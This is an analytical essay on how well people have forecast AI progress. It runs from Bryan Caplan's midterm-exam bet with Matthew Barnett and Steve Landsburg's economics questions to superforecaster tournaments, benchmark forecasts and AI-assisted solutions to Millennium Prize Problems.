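Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI, was surprised that Bryan Caplan found an AI's D on his midterm unimpressive. Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* quotes Scott Aaronson, who compared GPT to a chess-playing horse that people call unimpressive for winning only three games in ten. For most of Aaronson's life, an AI that could get a D on the exam would have been science fiction. Aaronson and Barnett were judging how fast computers had reached that grade. Caplan, who was judging the grade itself, agreed that it was impressive "in some sense" but couldn't get excited about it.

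Barnett offered to bet that AI would soon do much better. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, and the AI will get one attempt at each. Barnett wins if the AI, graded on the same scale as the students, earns an A or A- on at least five. Each man bet $500, and Barnett paid his share in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading was unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace the exam with an older one.

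Caplan's record as a bettor was a warning to anyone who took the other side, since he had won 24 bets in a row. A common way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of another success after *s* successes in *n* tries as

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

For 24 wins in 24 bets, this gives 25/26, or 96%. But Caplan chose which bets to accept, and the blog post *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* attributes his success to choosing them well. A commenter says that Caplan never stated how many bets he turned down. The 96% therefore applies only to bets like those he won, many of which were against people with extreme opinions.

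### From a D to an A

When GPT-4 took the same midterm about three months later, it scored 73, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Barnett also gave GPT-4 the exam and graded it 66. The answers also differed between the two attempts. Asked whether a selfish person should respond to credit market problems by staying in school longer, GPT-4 answered "false" for Caplan and "true", the correct answer, for Barnett.

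Caplan gave GPT-4 full marks on both questions about what a particular author had argued, questions that a model might answer from memory. Without those two questions, it would have scored 53 out of 80, or 66%, which would still have been an A.

In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. GPT got its first A about six years before he expected it to get As half the time. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He refused to concede the bet because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

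Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had earned an A on his earlier midterm because it had seen his blog post with the answers during training, though knowledgeable friends assured him that it had not. To check, he gave it a midterm from a new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class. A reader objected that parts of the answer key rewarded agreement with Caplan's politics. For example, GPT-4 lost five of the 15 points on universal basic income, partly because it did not say that the point of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy is a mistake. If the reader is right, the grading made the exam harder for GPT-4, so the A is no less impressive.

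### Landsburg's exam

Two days later, the economist Steve Landsburg published the opposite result in The Big Questions' *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023). GPT-4 scored four out of 90 on questions from his recent final exams, and an older ChatGPT scored zero. Within one week, GPT-4 had got 82% of the points on one professor's economics exam and 4% on another's.

Landsburg writes questions for which the obvious textbook answer is wrong. In one, a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price. A shopper who likes both equally wants to do the most good for society. GPT-4 chose the pear, reasoning that competitive markets are efficient. But in a competitive market the price equals the cost of producing one more unit, while a monopolist charges more than that cost. Since the prices are equal, the apple must have taken fewer resources to produce, so the shopper should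 buy the apple.

Landsburg admitted leaving some information out of another question and making an arithmetic mistake in its model answer. These errors can't explain an 86-point gap, and *GPT-4 Fails Economics* shows GPT-4 repeatedly using a memorized rule where it doesn't apply.

Language models kept failing the fruit question for longer than many of their other famous failures lasted. Claude 3 Opus also got it wrong in March 2024, according to Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg’s Economics Exam* (2024). It reached the right answer after several rounds of leading questions, which help only a user who already knows the answer. That August, at least 16 months after the failure began, Landsburg wrote that the latest ChatGPT still couldn't solve it. The failure was good evidence that the models of the time did not reason reliably about economics, but by Landsburg's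 account most intelligent professionals would have failed too. Marginal Revolution's *What aspiring economists aren’t being taught* (2024) quotes his remark that most of his second-year students can solve the question, but almost none of the lawyers, accountants, entrepreneurs and scientists he has asked can.

### Where the bet stands

The bet is still open in December 2026. Caplan told 80,000 Hours that he had considered AI "total vaporware", meaning software that companies announce but never deliver, until GPT-4 astonished him. He said that Barnett had been essentially right. Caplan will probably lose, since today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and Barnett can pick the best one available. Writing trickier exams would give Caplan his best chance of winning, but his students would have to take the same exams.

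Caplan has not become enthusiastic about AI's effect on the economy. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he also bet Barnett that real gross world product will not exceed 130% of its previous peak in any single year by 2043. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) acknowledges that AI has developed "much faster than most people expected" since 2017, but bets that humanity will survive until 2030.

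### How far should the A have moved him?

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a technology will succeed (*S*) after someone has seen new evidence (*E*). With *F* for failure, it is

P(*S* | *E*) = P(*E* | *S*) P(*S*) / [P(*E* | *S*) P(*S*) + P(*E* | *F*) P(*F*)]

Caplan's figure of "at least 95%" for technologies that disappoint implies a starting chance of success, or prior, of at most 5%. Suppose the prior is 5%, and that 38% of the technologies that succeed improve as quickly as from a D to an A in three months, while only 2% of those that disappoint do. Of 1,000 technologies, 50 would then succeed and 950 would disappoint, and 19 in each group would improve that quickly. A technology that improved that quickly would therefore have a 50% chance of success. In this example, such fast improvement is 19 times as likely among technologies that succeed. If it were only three times as likely,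 it would raise the chance of success from 5% to 14%.

Caplan's own statements show roughly how much he changed his mind about the bet. If "an even mix of As and Bs" means an independent 50% chance of an A on each exam, then Barnett had a 7/64 (11%) chance of getting at least five As out of six. After the A, Caplan put Barnett's chance at 85–90%. The odds in Barnett's favor rose from 7:57 to between 17:3 and 9:1, so Caplan treated the A as 46 to 73 times more likely if Barnett was going to win than if he was going to lose.

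Such a large update was reasonable for the bet, because an A on one of the exams is very direct evidence about the others. It would have been too large for the broader claim that AI will live up to its promoters' promises, because technologies that underdeliver also pass impressive tests fairly often. IBM's Watson, for example, beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but then disappointed as a medical product. Caplan's mistake in January 2023 was using a base rate for economic promises to forecast exam results.

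The second exam should count as weaker evidence than the first, because it involved the same model and the same grader. It was mainly useful for ruling out that GPT-4 had already seen the answers.

### Is the failure rate really 95%?

Caplan didn't list the technologies behind his figure, so nobody can check his count. But several researchers have counted how often published technology forecasts came true. The best-known test is Richard Albright's 2002 paper *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* It examines a list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 and considered very likely by the end of the century. The list included pocket telephones and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Albright asked a panel to judge the list after the deadline. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time. The share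 was about 80% in computing and communications and below half in every other field.

A 5% success rate would have meant about five arrivals, so Caplan's figure was far too low for this list. But Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. If "very likely" means 85% and 45 of the 100 innovations arrived, their Brier score is 0.41, where lower is better. Giving each innovation a 5% chance would also have scored 0.41, because 5% and 85% are equally far from 45%. Giving each a 50% chance would have scored 0.25.

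Albright credited the success of computing forecasts to steady trends that forecasters could extend, such as the falling cost of chips. Forecasters had no such trend to extend for artificial moons.

Shannon Fye and colleagues examined a broader collection of forecasts in their 2013 paper *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They tested nine attributes of a forecast, and only two of them, the method and the time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts and shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than those about other technologies, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

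Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated how long a technology would take about as often as they underestimated it. This comparison includes only technologies that arrived, because the others have no arrival date to check against the forecast. The finding therefore doesn't rule out the idea that people usually promise too much, and the broken promises Caplan had in mind include many technologies that never arrived.

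In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reached the most favorable verdict. They had experts assess forecasts from the 1990s of military technology in 2020, and called the overall accuracy "quite high". Forecasts about collecting and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects such as firepower and movement. Both men worked at the US Army's research laboratory, which pays for long-term research and has an interest in such forecasts being useful. The original forecasters knew the field and were not selling a product.

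Dan Luu's 2022 essay *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* is much harsher. Luu graded famous futurists and gave Ray Kurzweil, who is known for predicting rapid progress in computing, an accuracy of 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. In 2010, Kurzweil had judged 86% of his own 147 predictions for 2009 to be correct or essentially correct. He and Luu graded different lists, but much of a gap that wide must come from how strictly each read the wording. For example, a prediction that most people will use some device "routinely" can pass or fail depending on the grader. Holden Karnofsky also concluded in 2022 that futurists' record "seems fine", but Luu objected that this relied on generous grading.

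Caplan also appears in Luu's essay, with an accuracy of 100%. Luu attributes this, much as *Bets as forecasts* does, to Caplan's habit of betting against other people's bad predictions.

Caplan's 95% is therefore about right for celebrity futurists under strict grading, but much too high for specialists' forecasts. Albright, Fye's group, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about computing or information did better than others. A skeptic who applies a failure rate from flying cars or new energy sources to software is thus likely to be too pessimistic.

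### Promises and denials about AI

Predictions of human-level AI are an exception to this good record for computing. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and then-current predictions also resembled earlier ones that had already failed.

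This is good evidence that the experts of the time had no special insight into when human-level AI would arrive. It can't show that human-level AI is always 20 years away, because most of the recent predictions in the collection had not yet expired. Someone who said in 2010 that it was 15 to 25 years away was predicting that it would arrive between 2025 and 2035, a period that has only just begun.

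The best-known early promises about AI came from the field's founders. In 1958 the economist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within 20 years. *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

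Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. US training programs offered a record number of radiology positions in 2025, and hospitals that had followed his advice would have been short of doctors. Hinton has since said that he meant only reading images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, so even a program that read every scan better would not have replaced the whole job.

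Some predictions that a technology would never arrive were just as wrong. In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb suggested in an article that flight might be one of the problems that people can never solve. Part of his argument was that doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its wing area by four but its weight by eight, so a machine large enough to carry a person seemed too heavy to fly. But lift also grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine can make up the difference by flying about 41% faster, if its engine is powerful enough.

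The failure of the most prominent flying machine of the day seemed to support Simon Newcomb's doubts about powered flight. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had built it with War Department money, and it fell into the Potomac River on October 7, 1903. Two days later, The New York Times joked that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. This argument was wrong because it judged flight by the failure of Langley's product, when the best aircraft in the world belonged to Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers few readers had heard of.

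The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is often cited for writing, in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, that no program could play even amateur chess. Two years later he lost to an MIT program called Mac Hack. Dreyfus replied that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting what later ones could do, and on that reading his statement was accurate or nearly so. His underlying argument was less accurate. He thought that chess masters notice promising positions without counting out the moves, and that a machine limited to counting would not catch up. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second. Like Bar-Hillel on translation, Dreyfus described fairly well how people do the task, but machines didn't have to do it the same way.

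| Predictor | Claim | Predicted date | Outcome by early December 2026 | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, 1903 | A working flying machine | In 1 to 10 million years, as a joke | Ten weeks later | About 1 million too late |
| Newcomb, 1903 | Flight may be impossible | None | Eight weeks later | No date to score |
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Computer as chess champion | 1968 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | 29 too early |
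| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Computer proves an important theorem | 1968 | 1996, if the Robbins conjecture in algebra counts, or 2026 | 28 to 58 too early |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work | 1985 | Not achieved | 41 too early so far |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | No program plays amateur chess | None | Mac Hack beat him in 1967 | No date to score |
| Minsky, 1970, disputed | General intelligence of an average person | 1978 at the latest | Still in dispute | At least 45 too early, even if GPT-4 counts |
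| Hinton, 2016 | AI does better than radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Demand for radiologists was still growing in 2025 | At least 4 too early on the first date |

Like other collections of famous quotations, the table shows how large the errors of able people can be but not how common they are.

### Choosing the reference class

In January 2023, ChatGPT belonged to many reference classes, including much-hyped new technologies, computer programs, AI systems and language models. Technologies in these classes have succeeded at very different rates, so a forecast depends heavily on which class the forecaster thinks of.

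The table applies several of these rates to Caplan's bet. The figure for all of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts assumes that 45% succeeded. The two rates for language models are extrapolated from the retests described earlier to the six years from January 2023 to January 2029. One assumes that failures disappear as fast as they did on Marcus's selected GPT-2 prompts under strict grading, and the other uses the slower rate from the full set of GPT-3 tests.

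| Reference class | Chance of success | How many times likelier the evidence must be under success to reach even odds | Chance after evidence 19 times likelier under success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much-hyped technologies, by Caplan's estimate | 5% | 19 | 50% |
| Kurzweil's predictions, as graded by Luu | 7% | 13 | 59% |
| Language models' failures, full GPT-3 set | 26% | 2.8 | 87% |
| All of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts | 45% | 1.2 | 94% |
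| Their computing and communications forecasts | 80% | Already above even odds | 99% |
| Language models' failures, selected GPT-2 prompts | 87% | Already above even odds | 99% |

Strong evidence narrows the range from 5–87% to 50–99%, but doesn't remove the disagreement. The choice of reference class matters most at the start, when there is little evidence about the technology itself.

Scott Alexander calls the resulting argument "base rate ping pong", in which each side answers the other's base rate with a different one. Caplan gave 80,000 Hours an example from the debate over whether AI could destroy humanity. People who predicted the end of humanity have always been wrong, which suggests a very low risk. But the average death toll from past technologies that people could turn into weapons is high. Caplan still thinks some generalizations from past cases are better than others. Otherwise,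 he argues, nobody could learn anything from experience.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued for using the narrowest reference class for which there are reliable statistics. For the exam bet, this favors language models over technologies in general. But a narrower class has fewer cases, such as the nine GPT-2 prompts, so its rate can be badly off by chance.

Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, preferred the broadest homogeneous class, meaning one that no known factor divides into groups with different success rates. Kahn and Wiener's list isn't homogeneous, because the computing forecasts did so much better than the rest, so a forecaster who follows Salmon can't apply the overall rate to a computer program. AI also differs from the rest of computing, since nearly all the promises of human-level AI whose deadlines have passed have failed. Albright's 80% is thus a reasonable starting point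 for a cheaper chip or a faster network, but a poor one for a machine that can do any job.

Planners of large construction projects compare a new project with a class of past projects. Following an approach promoted by the economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg, they choose a class broad enough to give meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new project. This works well for railways and bridges because there are hundreds of them and their builders recorded the planned and actual costs. No such records exist for technologies as unusual as AI.

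Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Caplan for 80,000 Hours, suggested listing the five or ten classes that fit best and taking the average or median of their rates. For the six in the table, the average is 42% and the median about 36%. Either would have been a much better starting point for the exam bet than 5%. This method reduces the effect of one badly chosen class, but the result still depends on which classes are listed. A skeptic could lower the median by adding flying cars, the metaverse and blockchain as separate entries, and an enthusiast could raise it by adding smartphones and the internet.

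Two precautions make this kind of selection harder. A forecaster can list the reference classes before looking up their rates, as researchers list their hypotheses before an experiment. The outcome measured in each class should also match the outcome being forecast. Exam scores, sales and economic growth can change at very different speeds, and Caplan's expectation that AI would transform the economy only slowly was little help in predicting how soon it would pass his midterm.

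## Have careful forecasters done better?

Caplan gave his figure of 95% without counting any cases, so his mistake is weak evidence against skilled forecasters' use of base rates. The record of superforecasters is a better test. These are people who have ranked among the most accurate, usually the top 2%, in large tournaments on geopolitical questions. They usually start from past cases and trends, then adjust for what is unusual about the new case.

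### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Four of the 38 questions were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading. The table shows how likely each group thought it was that AI would progress as fast as it did, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

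| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One low percentage in this table isn't necessarily a mistake. Each row uses the result that occurred as its threshold, so a calibrated forecaster's percentages would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The superforecasters' four percentages were all 20.1% or lower. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have only about a 0.2% chance of four results that low (0.201⁴), and about a 4% chance of four as low as the experts'. But the questions weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores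 at once. The table is closer to evidence of one large surprise than of four, since someone who underestimated language models in 2022 would have missed on every row.

### Green hydrogen and carbon capture

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much.

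The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their errors were smaller than the superforecasters' on AI but larger on climate technology, so their better forecasts on AI may be due as much to optimism about their field as to knowledge of it.

Another difference is that the AI questions were, in this report's terms, about capability, while the carbon capture question was about deployment. A test score can jump as soon as one company trains a better model, even if nobody buys it. The amount of carbon dioxide captured depends on how many plants companies have financed and built, and somebody has to pay for each tonne. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found a similar split within AI in a Metaculus tournament it analyzed. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and publications and, to a lesser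 extent, economic indicators.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions concerned rare events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The "no change" rule is an extreme version of skepticism, and it would have missed all the AI results in the table.

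### Steinhardt's contest

An earlier contest had already shown that forecasters underestimated language models. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes for forecasts of four benchmarks on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt 2022) reported the first results. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened, and forecasters expected 12.7% by June 30, 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Progress was slightly faster than they expected in recognizing actions in videos and slightly slower in recognizing images altered to fool the software.

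The size of the MATH error depended on luck. Google's Minerva model, which raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A better measure of the surprise is that forecasters had not expected AI to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was fast.

Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the score would exceed 50.3% by 2026.

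Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and wrote down his reasons. Accuracy on MATH reached 69.6%, near the middle of the range he had predicted. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked himself and the Metaculus community first, then the AI experts from the 2022 tournament, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. He had previously thought experts were worse than professional forecasters, but he had been judging them by hallway conversations, and they did better when they had to write down probabilities.

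The superforecasters erred partly because they missed the latest result. In the first round of the 2022 tournament, they gave a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, although Minerva reached 50% at about the time they answered. They raised their forecasts in the later round.

### Forecasts made in 2025

The institute has surveyed a larger group since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, who answer questions every month alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, checked its forecasts and his own a year later. He concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the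 most, and that experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

A different group did well on some of the same questions. Around the beginning of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict that year's AI progress, and 421 replied. Most respondents with AI experience had five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened. In the table, annualized revenue means what a company would earn in a full year at its current rate.

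| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest readers | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Panel's experts | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | AI Digest readers | 88% | 80.9% |
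| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest readers | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest readers | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most of the panel's but still much too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of scores in percentage points, although on the curve that benchmark scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as 10% to 20%.

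Forecasters can allow for that curve by projecting the ratio of right answers to wrong ones instead of the score. FrontierMath rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, so that ratio grew about 34-fold, from 0.02 to 0.69. At the same pace, it would have grown another 14-fold in the first nine months of 2026 (34^0.75), giving a score of about 91%, close to the actual 94%. But the result depends heavily on the starting score. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% in late 2024, while the survey was running, and starting from 24% instead of 2% gives a forecast of only 55%.

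The AI Digest readers were more accurate than Todd partly because they were predicting a shorter period. Readers who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Similarly, participants' accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought AI was in the long run.

### The Millennium problems

Forecasters' biggest errors were about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054. AI researchers expected faster progress on some other tasks. A year earlier, the 2,778 respondents to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) together gave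 at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment website from scratch and write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's.

OpenAI published its solution to one of the seven on September 8, 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for more than 90 years whether a smooth flow can suddenly develop infinite speed. OpenAI's proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026), about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model found the argument in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to check it in Lean. Sam Altman put the cost at around $10 million. The solution came after 21 months, though the researchers had expected to wait about 30 years.

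VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems also helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians were surprised too. After OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought one of them was "complete science fiction".

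Experts on the institute's panel had answered a similar question in August and September 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives their median probabilities that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those with low forecasts used a base rate: people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate of one solution per 175 problem-years, the chance of solving at least one of the six remaining problems was about 8% by the end of 2027 and about 41% by the end of 2040. The experts' forecasts were somewhat higher, so they made some allowance for AI, but far too little, because the base rate described how fast people solve such problems without AI.

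Other panelists argued from product failure. One expert wrote that current AI seemed unable to do this kind of creative mathematics "at all", and several thought AI would need an entirely new architecture to do it. They may have been right about the models of 2025, but they assumed the weakness would last, and a year later it was gone. Todd made a milder version of the same mistake when he gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He thought solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier for AI than having a new idea.

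In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, gave forecasts of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 forecast was low mainly because of the question's rules, not AI. He reads the question as counting a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, which the institute's rules don't allow until at least two years after publication. OpenAI's solution can't meet that condition before September 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve as "no".

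Mayland will therefore get a Brier score of 0.0004 on that question and the median expert will get 0.01, both nearly perfect. If the question had been whether AI would find a correct proof by then, the same forecasts would have scored 0.96 and 0.81, close to the worst possible. Reading the rules was good forecasting, but anyone who saw only the scores would think the panel had foreseen how slowly AI would advance in mathematics. The rules also don't explain why the median expert gave a 40% chance that AI would not have done it by 2040.

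Metaculus has a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The independence requirement could matter, because *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes a dispute over how much the Navier–Stokes solution owes to earlier human research.

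Surveys like these also stop people from changing their story afterwards. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. He complains that people who once denied it could happen now say that nobody ever doubted it.

### The economy and company leaders

Forecasters did better on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Todd notes that most of them, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and that there have been none. They deserve only modest credit, because the "no change" rule would have predicted the same. But their forecast was more accurate than those of enthusiasts like Eric Schmidt, who expected most programmers to lose their jobs by 2026. The AI Digest readers even overestimated public concern. Their median forecast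 was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and only about 0.6% did.

Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, meaning that its capabilities grow faster than they are put to use. He applied this idea to driverless taxis, which provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. Assuming that share would double every year, he forecast 2.2% in 2027 and about 17% in 2030. The panel's median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland thinks his forecast was lower because he gave more weight to factories and city-by-city regulation.

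Revenue is the clearest exception. The AI Digest readers mostly expected it to double or triple in 2025, but it grew almost fivefold. Even *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario of extremely fast progress, was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Companies can sell a better model over the internet the day it is ready, so revenue depends less on construction than hydrogen or taxis do.

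The leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, but Todd thinks only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18. But *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small website AI Forecast Ledger, counts only one success among five predictions whose deadlines had passed by September. The misses include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. These findings are compatible, because the site marks a prediction wrong if it misses its deadline, whether by a month or a decade. Five famous predictions are also too few to give a reliable success rate, and one of them is Hinton's about radiologists, which he made long before ChatGPT.

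Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, fits Todd's rule well. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. OpenAI solved one, Navier–Stokes, about two months after that deadline, so he was nearly right about the date but wrong about the company. Panelists with high forecasts often cited his statement, while some with low forecasts dismissed what companies say about themselves. Mayland called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his forecast.

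### How much these results prove

The record contains less independent evidence than it appears to, because most of the errors since 2021 have the same cause. Language models improved faster than people expected at tasks with checkable answers. A forecaster who was optimistic about that trend beats a more careful colleague on nearly every question, and will lose just as consistently if the trend stops.

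Forecasts about benchmarks also favor people who expect fast progress. Researchers usually build benchmarks from tasks that current models fail and that a program can grade, and AI companies then train their models to do better on those tasks. Few people make forecasts about work that is hard to grade, where progress may be slower.

The tests have faults. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The panel made its forecasts before the update, so a little of the jump from 40% to 94% may come from better questions.

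Superforecasters have made similar objections to ForecastBench, which tests whether AI can forecast as well as they can. The panel's median superforecaster expected AI to pass it by 2028, earlier than the experts did. But Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many of them thought passing would prove little. They objected that the human score dates from a single exercise in 2024, that many questions concern weather or sports, and that so many AI systems take the test that one may eventually pass by chance. These objections are sound, though Good Judgment employs superforecasters and has an interest in their staying ahead of AI.

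### Revised dates

The panel's members were only slightly more optimistic when they were surveyed again in April and May 2026. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The panel also estimated when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI that can do nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical job better than about 90% of the professionals who do that job. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

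In the same survey, the panelists predicted METR's time horizon at 80% success, the length of task an AI completes four times out of five. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Larger revisions came after the summer. On November 10 the AI Futures Project wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Its most optimistic author had previously given a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026)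 in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who cited the Navier–Stokes solution as evidence, now expects superintelligence by 2030 and possibly in 2027, 凤凰网 reports.

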